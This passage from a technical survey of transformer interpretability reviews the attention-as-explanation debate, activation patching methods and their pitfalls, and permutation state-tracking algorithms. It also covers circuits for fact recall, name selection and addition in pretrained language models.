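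They prove a similar limit for single weight matrices. With high probability, one can prune a large random transformer into close copies of two different smaller networks while keeping any one chosen matrix the same in both. This limit doesn't apply to methods that combine the matrices along each route through the network, such as Huang and colleagues' decompilation.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

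Researchers had argued about attention maps before these bracket experiments, mostly using older architectures. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and a single attention layer averages the results. For one negative film review, the attention map emphasised the word "waste". They found other attention weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction with the rest of the network unchanged.

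They also compared attention with the effect of small changes to each word. On the text-classification tasks, the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Mixing by earlier layers would explain this difference, since in the recurrent network the vector at "was" can already contain information about "waste".

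Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, so no single network produced them. They did manage to train whole networks that made the same predictions with different attention, but these maps differed less than Jain and Wallace's. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. For film reviews, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.905 with ordinary attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The ordinary weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

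Some of the datasets were poor tests for either side because the learned attention weights barely improved performance. On one set of news articles, replacing them with equal weights lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

#### A later defence

A head's output is $AT$, where $A$ is the attention map and row $j$ of $T$ is the vector that position $j$ supplies. On long sequences, many changes to $A$ leave $AT$ the same. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to remove the part of $A$ that has no effect on the output. Their "efficient attention" removes this part from each row while keeping the row's sum at 1, so two maps with the same output have the same efficient attention.

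This is a sensible way to compare maps, and it includes the values that an ordinary map omits. Naim and Asher also claim that efficient attention never contains negative weights, but a small example disproves this. If three positions supply the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the head's output is 0.03. Their procedure changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These give the same output and still add up to 1, but because one is negative, they are no longer shares of attention.

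Naim and Asher also argue that different efficient attention leads to different predictions. But the mathematics guarantees only that the head's output will differ, and that difference may not affect later parts of the network. The method also would not help with the bracket example, because it leaves a row of equal weights unchanged. Naim and Asher accept that a complete explanation must also cover the residual stream, layer normalisation and the feed-forward part.

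#### Changing attention and measuring behaviour

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers moved from looking at attention maps to intervening on heads. One reason was a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, in which removing the heads with the highest average attention weights did not necessarily hurt performance the most. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that more recent work still presents attention patterns but more often backs them with causal tests.

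In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. If these tokens helped the models by receiving attention, the increase should have led the models to make better use of earlier text.

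GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances and got 0.3 points worse at long ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what the network has computed at their positions rather than how much attention they receive. This is plausible, but they confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, and many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the intervention may have moved less attention.

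Their second argument is weaker. They report that the rate at which attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves a fact. But in their own figures, attention fades most in GPT-2, which scores 10% on retrieval at 80 tokens, less in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which scores 58.5%, and least in OPT-1.3B, which scores 84%. Three models are too few to establish a link, but the scores are in the order we would expect if there were one.

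### Where maps help

Attention maps are more useful when a task mainly involves moving symbols from one place to another. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied one such task, following a chain of references. For example, given a = 3, b = a and c = b, finding the value of c takes three steps. Muşat's version interleaves four chains and represents the symbols with random vectors.

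Muşat trained three networks with 12 layers and one head per layer, so each layer had a single attention map to read. Most heads did nothing useful. In every network, the first useful head linked the two symbols of each pair, much like the first step of the copying program. After that, the three circuits were very different. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough, so training found solutions but not the smallest ones.

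Evidence for these circuits also comes from changing the maps and measuring the error. Muşat replaced the maps of the useless heads with uniform or fixed ones, and those of the useful heads with handwritten maps that had a weight of 1 on the expected position and 0 everywhere else. The networks' mean squared error was below 0.01 before these changes and below 0.05 after them. Removing any one of the remaining attention paths then raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for the first useful head, where it was between 0.05 and 0.1. This exception makes sense because the first head mainly helps later heads find the right positions, and the handwritten maps already gave them those positions.

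To learn these solutions, the networks also had to output every symbol along the chain, not just the last. In a separate experiment, all 64 networks that had to output only the last symbol failed. The multiplication network whose attention tree Bai and colleagues traced had also depended on intermediate steps during training.

It is less clear how far such success carries over to language models, where computation is spread across many heads. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019 that seem to disagree. In one, researchers switched off single heads and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no interpretable pattern. In the other, researchers pruned heads while the rest adapted, and most of the remaining heads had a recognisable function. Wen and colleagues suggest that the studies measured different kinds of importance. Letting the other heads adapt may be more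 realistic, but the pruned network may no longer work like the original.

#### Training a model to have readable maps

If maps are hard to read because attention is spread out, one can train a model to use less of it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this to models that had already learned to predict text. They gave each pair of positions a gate $g_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1, and multiplied the usual attention weight by it:

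$$\alpha_{ij}\rightarrow g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij},\qquad P(g_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}.$$

Further training reduced the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss near a set target. Unlike a small softmax weight, a closed gate lets no information through, so an empty square on the new map means the head moved no information between those two positions.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
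|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The losses ended within 0.01 of their targets, so removing nearly all the connections did little harm. To see whether the models had become easier to explain, Draye and colleagues gave GPT-2 a string of letters to copy. They ranked the heads using activation patching and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. It took 61 heads in the original model and nine in the sparse one, and the maps of those nine had the usual pattern for copying. Across several tasks in both models, the sparse versions took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to explain.

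A small transformer trained in the ordinary way on two-digit addition spread its attention over many positions. When it was trained with a penalty on open gates, its first layer attended to the two digits to be added, and the next layer attended to the carry only when there was one.

These maps describe the models after the extra training. A similar loss does not show that the original GPT-2 copied letters by the same mechanism, only with more heads, since the extra training may have replaced the original mechanism. The gates also leave the values and the feed-forward parts as dense as before. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

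## Tracing causes by swapping activations: how models track a changing state

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for studying a network's internals into those that only observe, such as attention maps and probes, and those that intervene, such as activation patching. Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, so any change in the output must come from that activation.

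The method needs two inputs with different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is "Paris", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". The steps are:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
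3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris", then repeat the last two steps for other activations.

A common measure starts from the logit difference $D$, which is the network's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted one. The normalised logit difference is

$$\mathrm{NLD}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

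The score is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean preference. Suppose $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is then $(2+4)/(4+4)=0.75$, so the copied activation recovers three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

### Choices that change the result

In the original causal tracing of facts, researchers corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. The alternative is to use a matched prompt, such as the one about the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect of the middle feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts.

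They suspect that noise puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In GPT-2 Small, a few heads complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" by copying the name "Mary" into the answer. These heads normally give Mary 0.58 of their attention. With a matched prompt, the heads did the same job with the names exchanged, but with noise they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. This evidence is tentative, and noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. On some arithmetic tasks, matched prompts produced sharper ones.

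The difference between the two prompts also limits what patching can find. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they missed most of the three heads that copy the name. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

The direction of the swap matters too. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two tests can disagree, using two components that feed into a third:

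| The third component needs | Clean value of one copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted value of one copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the others | No effect | Answer breaks |
| Either of the others | Answer returns | No effect |

A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both components.

The choice of metric can make an effect look larger or smaller. If only two answers are possible, logit differences of 4, −4 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 88.1% for the clean answer, so the patch that recovered 0.75 of the logit difference recovers 0.90 of the probability. A weaker patch that reached −2 would recover 0.25 of the logit difference but only 0.10 of the probability. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability,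 but 1.22 times when they measured logit difference.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If that answer already has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that damaged the network until it had no preference would score 0.5 in the example above without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit difference, but advise checking the individual scores and several other metrics.

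Finally, researchers can patch one activation or many at once. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers together, and the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. These results describe the whole window, and the layer at its centre may have little effect by itself.

### Following a hundred rearrangements

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses patching to study how transformers track a changing state. The networks read a sequence of permutations, each rearranging three or five objects, and must give the current order of the objects after each one. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120.

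Replacing any one action with a different one changes the final order, so the task is as sensitive to its input as parity is. Many other tracking tasks, such as simulating a finite automaton, reduce to the five-object version.

This task also involves parity. Every permutation is a series of swaps of two objects, and it is odd or even according to the number of swaps. To find the parity of the current order, a network only has to determine whether it has read an odd number of odd actions, regardless of their sequence.

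Li and colleagues considered four algorithms and worked out what patching and probing would show for each. For patching, they changed only the first action of a sequence, then copied in the clean activations from the original run at every position up to some point in one layer. They used the normalised logit difference to measure how well this restored the final answer. The shortest stretch that restores the answer shows how far the effect of the first action has travelled by that layer. They also trained linear probes to read the current order, or its parity, from each layer.

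| Algorithm | Method | Positions to restore after layer $l$ | What probes can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Apply one more action in each layer | $l+1$ | Orders for about $l$ more positions, growing linearly |
| Parallel | Compute every order in a fixed number of layers | The whole sequence, once those layers are done | Every order and its parity after those layers |
| Associative | Join neighbouring blocks of actions, doubling their length | $2^l$ | Orders for about $2^l$ positions |
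| Parity-associative | Compute parity in a few early layers and the rest by joining blocks | $2^l$ for partial recovery; the whole sequence for full recovery once parity is done | Parity early at every position; orders as in the associative algorithm |

After five layers, for example, a probe should be able to read about 32 of the 100 orders if the network uses the associative algorithm, but only about six if it works sequentially.

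### Eight actions in three layers

The associative algorithm depends on the fact that the grouping of actions doesn't affect their combined result, so $a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. At layer $l$, each position joins its own block to the block that ends $2^{l-1}$ positions earlier:

$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

For eight actions, numbered 0 to 7, the positions hold the combined effect of these blocks:

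| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 | 0–5 | 0–6 | 0–7 |

If F swaps the first two objects and L swaps the last two, then applying the sequence F L F F L L F L to ABC one swap at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA, BCA, BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

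The associative algorithm reaches the answer in three rounds. In the first, FL becomes a rotation that sends the first object to the end, turning ABC into BCA, while FF and LL cancel out, so the four pairs become "rotate", "nothing", "nothing" and "rotate". The second round combines these into two blocks of one rotation each. The third combines the blocks into two rotations, which turn ABC into CAB.

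Suppose the corrupted sequence starts with L instead of F. After layer 1, the final answer depends on the first action through position 1, so restoring two positions repairs the answer. After layer 2 the repair takes four positions, and after layer 3 it takes all eight. In a sequential network the numbers would be two, three and four.

A hundred actions need seven layers, since $2^7=128$. *T^2MLR* (2026), which proposes a transformer with added recurrence, describes this as the shallowest solution that ordinary transformers are known to learn for five objects.

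### Two algorithms from the same training procedure

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 actions for each number of objects and used 90% of them for training. They did most of their analysis on Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on text, which they trained further on the task. They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of other sizes, some pretrained on text and some starting from random weights.

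The results fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. When a model's patching results matched one algorithm, its probe results always matched the same one. Both groups occurred with three objects and with five. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned.

The best evidence that the second group used parity comes from splitting the patching results by whether the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. When they did, both kinds of model showed the doubling pattern. When they did not, the associative models still showed it, but the parity-associative models settled the parity for the whole sequence at once, at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring a stretch of positions gave answers with the correct parity before those layers and the wrong parity after them. The answer therefore depended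 on the parity in these layers, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Li and colleagues say that a matching signature is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an algorithm. They also don't specify how a parity-associative model joins blocks once parity is known, and the way it represents the remaining information differs between runs. With three objects, the internal vectors form a triangular prism with parity along one axis, while with five they separate into clusters that mostly reflect the position of a single object.

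These models learned parity, but the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed on strings of only eight symbols. A likely reason is that Altabaa's group gave one label for each string, whereas here the loss covers the order after every action, so training can begin with very short cases. The models did learn short sequences before long ones. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) also reports that transformers quickly become unable to track permutations when the training data show the state less often.

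### Which algorithm appears, and how to steer it

GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Model size made little difference. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified each model by its accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without patching every model.

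This early test works because an associative model improves on parity and on the full order together, while a parity-associative model learns the parity of all 100 positions before it learns the orders.

Associative models were generally accurate on longer sequences. Both kinds were almost perfect up to a certain length and much less accurate beyond it, but that length was usually shorter for the parity-associative models. They still got the parity right on somewhat longer sequences. In a separate experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on progressively longer sequences, and all five learned to handle 25 actions. Only the two that learned the associative algorithm could extend this to 50 actions; the other three had learned the parity-associative algorithm.

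Training on another task first could determine which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This included pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Randomly initialized models always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where certain permutations tended to occur together. A second set of documents with different statistics had the same effect.

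Predicting the next symbol in completely random documents made no difference, so extra training alone doesn't explain the change. The effect of the parity task is easy to understand, because the model starts the main task with weights that already compute parity. It is less clear why the artificial documents favour the associative algorithm.

### What the attention maps added

Patching had shown when parity reached the final position, but not which heads had gathered it. The attention maps suggested some candidates. In the early layers of parity-associative models, Li and colleagues found heads that attended almost entirely to odd actions. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones:

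| Model | Highest score, three objects | Highest score, five objects |
|---|---|---|
| Parity-associative | 90.1% | 83.6% |
| Associative | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Some of these heads covered only part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end. In associative models, the maps showed longer links in later layers, roughly like the tree of blocks in the algorithm. To make this pattern visible, the researchers kept only weights that were above 0.95, ranked among the strongest for both positions, and connected to the final answer. Even then, redundant and crossing links remained.

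The maps alone could not have established either algorithm. A head that attends to odd actions might pass on their number, their positions or something unrelated to parity, and later layers might not use its output. A model without such heads could still compute parity, since a head with uniform attention could count odd actions through its values, as in the bracket example. The tree shows a possible route for blocks of combined actions, but doesn't show that they travel along it. The patching and probing results support these interpretations. A direct test of the parity heads would be to change their outputs and see whether the parity of the answer changed.

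### Solutions that training did not find

Li and colleagues found no model that used the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm, even where the models could in theory implement them. The sequential algorithm needs another layer for each action, so a 12-layer model could use it to track about 13 actions, but not 100. The probes showed the doubling pattern even on sequences short enough for the sequential algorithm.

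The parallel algorithm is a more telling case. With three objects, an algorithm exists whose depth doesn't grow with the sequence. Any reordering consists of either $k$ rotations or F followed by $k$ rotations. Let $k_i$ be the number of rotations in action $i$ and let $e_i$ be the parity after that action. The number of rotations in the current order is then

$$K_t=(-1)^{e_t}\sum_{i\le t}(-1)^{e_i}k_i \pmod 3.$$

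In the eight-action example, F includes no rotations and L includes one, because L has the same effect as F followed by a rotation. The four L's contribute +1, −1, +1 and +1, which add up to two rotations, so the answer is again CAB.

A network that already has the parity at every position could get this sum from a plain average. It would then have to recover an exact remainder from that average, which is also what makes parity difficult. The parity-associative models learned the first half of this solution but computed the rest by joining blocks. Li and colleagues did not write out weights for the parallel solution in the architectures they trained, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with such a construction.

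*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason why transformers don't find step-by-step solutions. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so learning one step helps with sequences of any length. A transformer's layers have separate weights, and every position can draw on the whole sequence so far. In experiments with modular addition, what recurrent networks learned at one length improved their performance at others. Transformers carried over little or nothing between lengths, and training on several lengths sometimes made them worse.

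Training doesn't reliably find the associative algorithm either. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from random weights on permutations of five objects, using 36 seeds at each of three depths. None learned in a way that resembled the associative algorithm. The models learned parity first in 33 of 36 runs with 4 layers, 28 with 8 layers and 31 with 12 layers. Longer training might change these figures, but they show that the even split among Li and colleagues' GPT-2 models doesn't hold for transformers in general.

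Some of these networks learn to track little more than parity. After five million training steps on four objects, one four-layer transformer was accurate for only the first nine actions. Over positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it got the full order right 8.28% of the time, about what guessing among the 12 orders with that parity would give. Joining blocks in pairs would take a four-layer network only as far as 16 actions, so the architecture may explain the failure at 100, but it less easily explains the failure between 10 and 16.

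Recurrent networks did learn to track step by step. Zhang and Li trained six of them on the 60 even permutations of five objects, and all six became almost perfect, though one later got worse. Partway through training, each network could track the locations of two objects, which left three possible orders. The researchers then copied a small part of the internal state from one sequence into another and let the second sequence continue. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the locations copied from the first sequence, updated by the second sequence's actions. When they copied everything except that part, 89.1% to 99.9% of the predictions still followed the second sequence. The two swaps give strong evidence that this small part of the state carries the locations forward.

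### Tracking objects described in words

The permutation models were trained specifically for their task, and ordinary language models may track changes differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" and a question about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token of the question correctly identified whether an object was in the box asked about almost 90% of the time. Probes for the location of every mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%.

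Earlier layers did not contain the box's earlier contents, which they would have if the model applied the changes one layer at a time. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question. They think their results may differ from Li and colleagues' because the instructions name the objects, so the model can look up an answer without updating a complete record. With permutations, no single action contains the answer.

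A failed linear probe can't show that the information is absent, but a patching experiment also suggests that it is. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), copying activations from just after a sentence that swaps the contents of two boxes mainly affected the answer about one box. Copying activations from the position where the model answers had a stronger effect and changed the answers about all the boxes.

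## What causal tracing has found in pretrained language models

Li and colleagues could list four possible algorithms for permutations before they patched anything. Researchers usually have no such list for a model trained on ordinary text, so they patch components to find which ones matter, then try to work out what those components compute. They have studied three behaviours most closely this way: recalling a fact, choosing the right name in a sentence, and adding two numbers.

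### Recalling a fact

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". An attention map might show that the last position draws on the subject's name, but it would not show whether the vector at the name already contained "Seattle" or, if it did, what put it there.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced 1,000 facts by patching clean activations into runs with random noise on the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual stream vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt,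 where the model makes its prediction.

Restoring a vector in an early layer might help only because later feed-forward parts then receive a clean input. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored vectors while keeping the feed-forward outputs at the same position fixed at their noisy values. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. They saw no such contrast when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. They conclude that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recognise the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. If they are right, an attention map shows the fact being copied but not the feed-forward step that retrieves it.

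Restoring the best single vector recovers less than half of what the noise destroyed. Even that figure may be too high, since Zhang and Nanda found that noise exaggerates the feed-forward peaks in this model. The experiment finds where the retrieval happens but doesn't show how a vector for "Space Needle" becomes one for "Seattle". Meng and colleagues later changed facts by editing the weights of one middle layer, but that doesn't show that tracing predicts the best place to edit.

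### Choosing the right name

The correct next word in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, chooses between the two names. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference in score was 3.56.

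They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head. Path patching changes only what the head sends directly to a chosen target, such as the output scores or the queries of a later head. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name. In the example, the main steps of the circuit are:

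| Position | Type of head | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "went" | Previous-token | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token | First "John" | That the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Second "John" | Induction | "went" | The same, found through the previous-token heads |
| Final "to" | S-inhibition | Second "John" | The repeated name and its position, as part of the next heads' queries |
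| Final "to" | Name mover | "Mary" | The name "Mary" |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads influence the answer by changing where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This path mostly carries information about position. Changing the position recorded by the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

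Attention maps of this circuit are misleading. The name movers attend mainly to the right name, but the maps don't show why they prefer it. The S-inhibition heads give an attention weight of 0.51 to the second "John", so a reader might think they support the wrong answer. Two other heads have the same attention pattern as the name movers but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Distinguishing them from the name movers requires examining the vectors they write or intervening on the model.

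The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original score difference. But removing all the name movers from the model reduced the difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then tested whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model had the same effect. It did for random sets of heads and for whole types of head. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original difference, so the model evidently has other routes to the answer.

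The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward parts. Removing any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but removing them all made the task impossible. The circuit also explains only the choice between two names, not the whole prediction. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small's accuracy on this task is only 79.7%, probably because the paper requires the right name to beat every other token, not just "John".

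Knowing the circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model rejects repeated names, repeating the right one should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so extra text alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

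### Adding two numbers

For a prompt such as "36+59=", the important attention heads mostly copy the two numbers to the last position. Their attention maps show where the numbers come from but not how the model adds them. Two groups have looked for the addition method in the feed-forward layers and described it very differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums of numbers below 100 right. They found that these models represent a number $a$ by its size and its position on four circles:

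$$a,\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

This code is called a helix because a line combined with a circle makes one. The proposed method for addition is the clock algorithm that small networks use for modular addition. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the method adds their angles, 216° and 324°, to get 540°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, which is the position of 5. The circle with period 100 gives 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95.

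To test whether GPT-J uses this code, they patched in a fitted helix of nine numbers instead of the full activation for $a$. They compared it with the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The table shows how much each patch raised the right answer's score, at the best layer:

| Task | Full activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
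| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

On addition, the helix does 86% as well as the full activation, which is strong evidence that the model uses it. On three of the other tasks, it does worse than the general-purpose comparison, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

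In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the feed-forward neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of that performance.

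Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Because the pizza algorithm also ends with waves in $a+b$, they have better evidence for a circular code than for the specific method they name, the clock. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum also had a weaker effect on the answer than in the other two models.

#### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, across all four arithmetic operations. In Llama-3-8B, they found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic in the middle and late layers. Many fired for a recognisable pattern, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, neurons for both patterns fire, and each slightly raises the model's score for the answer 158. On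 this account, the model gets the right answer because many such small contributions add up, and it doesn't need a step-by-step procedure.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if 60% of the prompts overlapped, and they had chosen the types of rule by eye. Interventions provide better evidence. On prompts where a rule applied, switching off all of its neurons lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from those matched to rules that fitted a given prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of other important neurons did much less damage.

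Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit of attention heads and feed-forward parts accounts for 96% of the model's performance. That figure is the average of the right answer's score relative to the highest score of any answer, not the share of questions the circuit answers correctly. An average below 100% means the circuit sometimes ranks a wrong answer first.

They also asked why the model makes mistakes. On the sums it got wrong, the rules that applied gave slightly less support to the right answer than on the sums it got right. A shortage of rules was not the reason, since more rules applied to the sums it got wrong.

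#### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both groups found that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, where a small share of the feed-forward neurons do most of the remaining computation. One account would describe a neuron that fires when the first number is even as a heuristic, and the other would describe it as a wave with period 2. Likewise, a wave with a longer period, cut off at a threshold, can pick out a range of answers.

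The two accounts disagree about whether these neurons form a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages: the model first builds a code for the sum, then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection. Their removal experiments show that each group of neurons matters for the prompts that fit its pattern, but this would also be true if the neurons were parts of an ordered calculation. Similarly, finding the circular code doesn't establish that the whole calculation passes through it. Nikankin and colleagues' account also covers multiplication and division, where the helix is less successful.

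### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and single neurons can be awkward units, because each may do several unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the feed-forward parts with a larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a word or a range of numbers. At layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and together with earlier features they reconstruct the feed-forward output $y^\ell$:

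$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell\right),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the error in $\hat y^\ell$ and penalises active features. Replacing the feed-forward parts with these features gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model.

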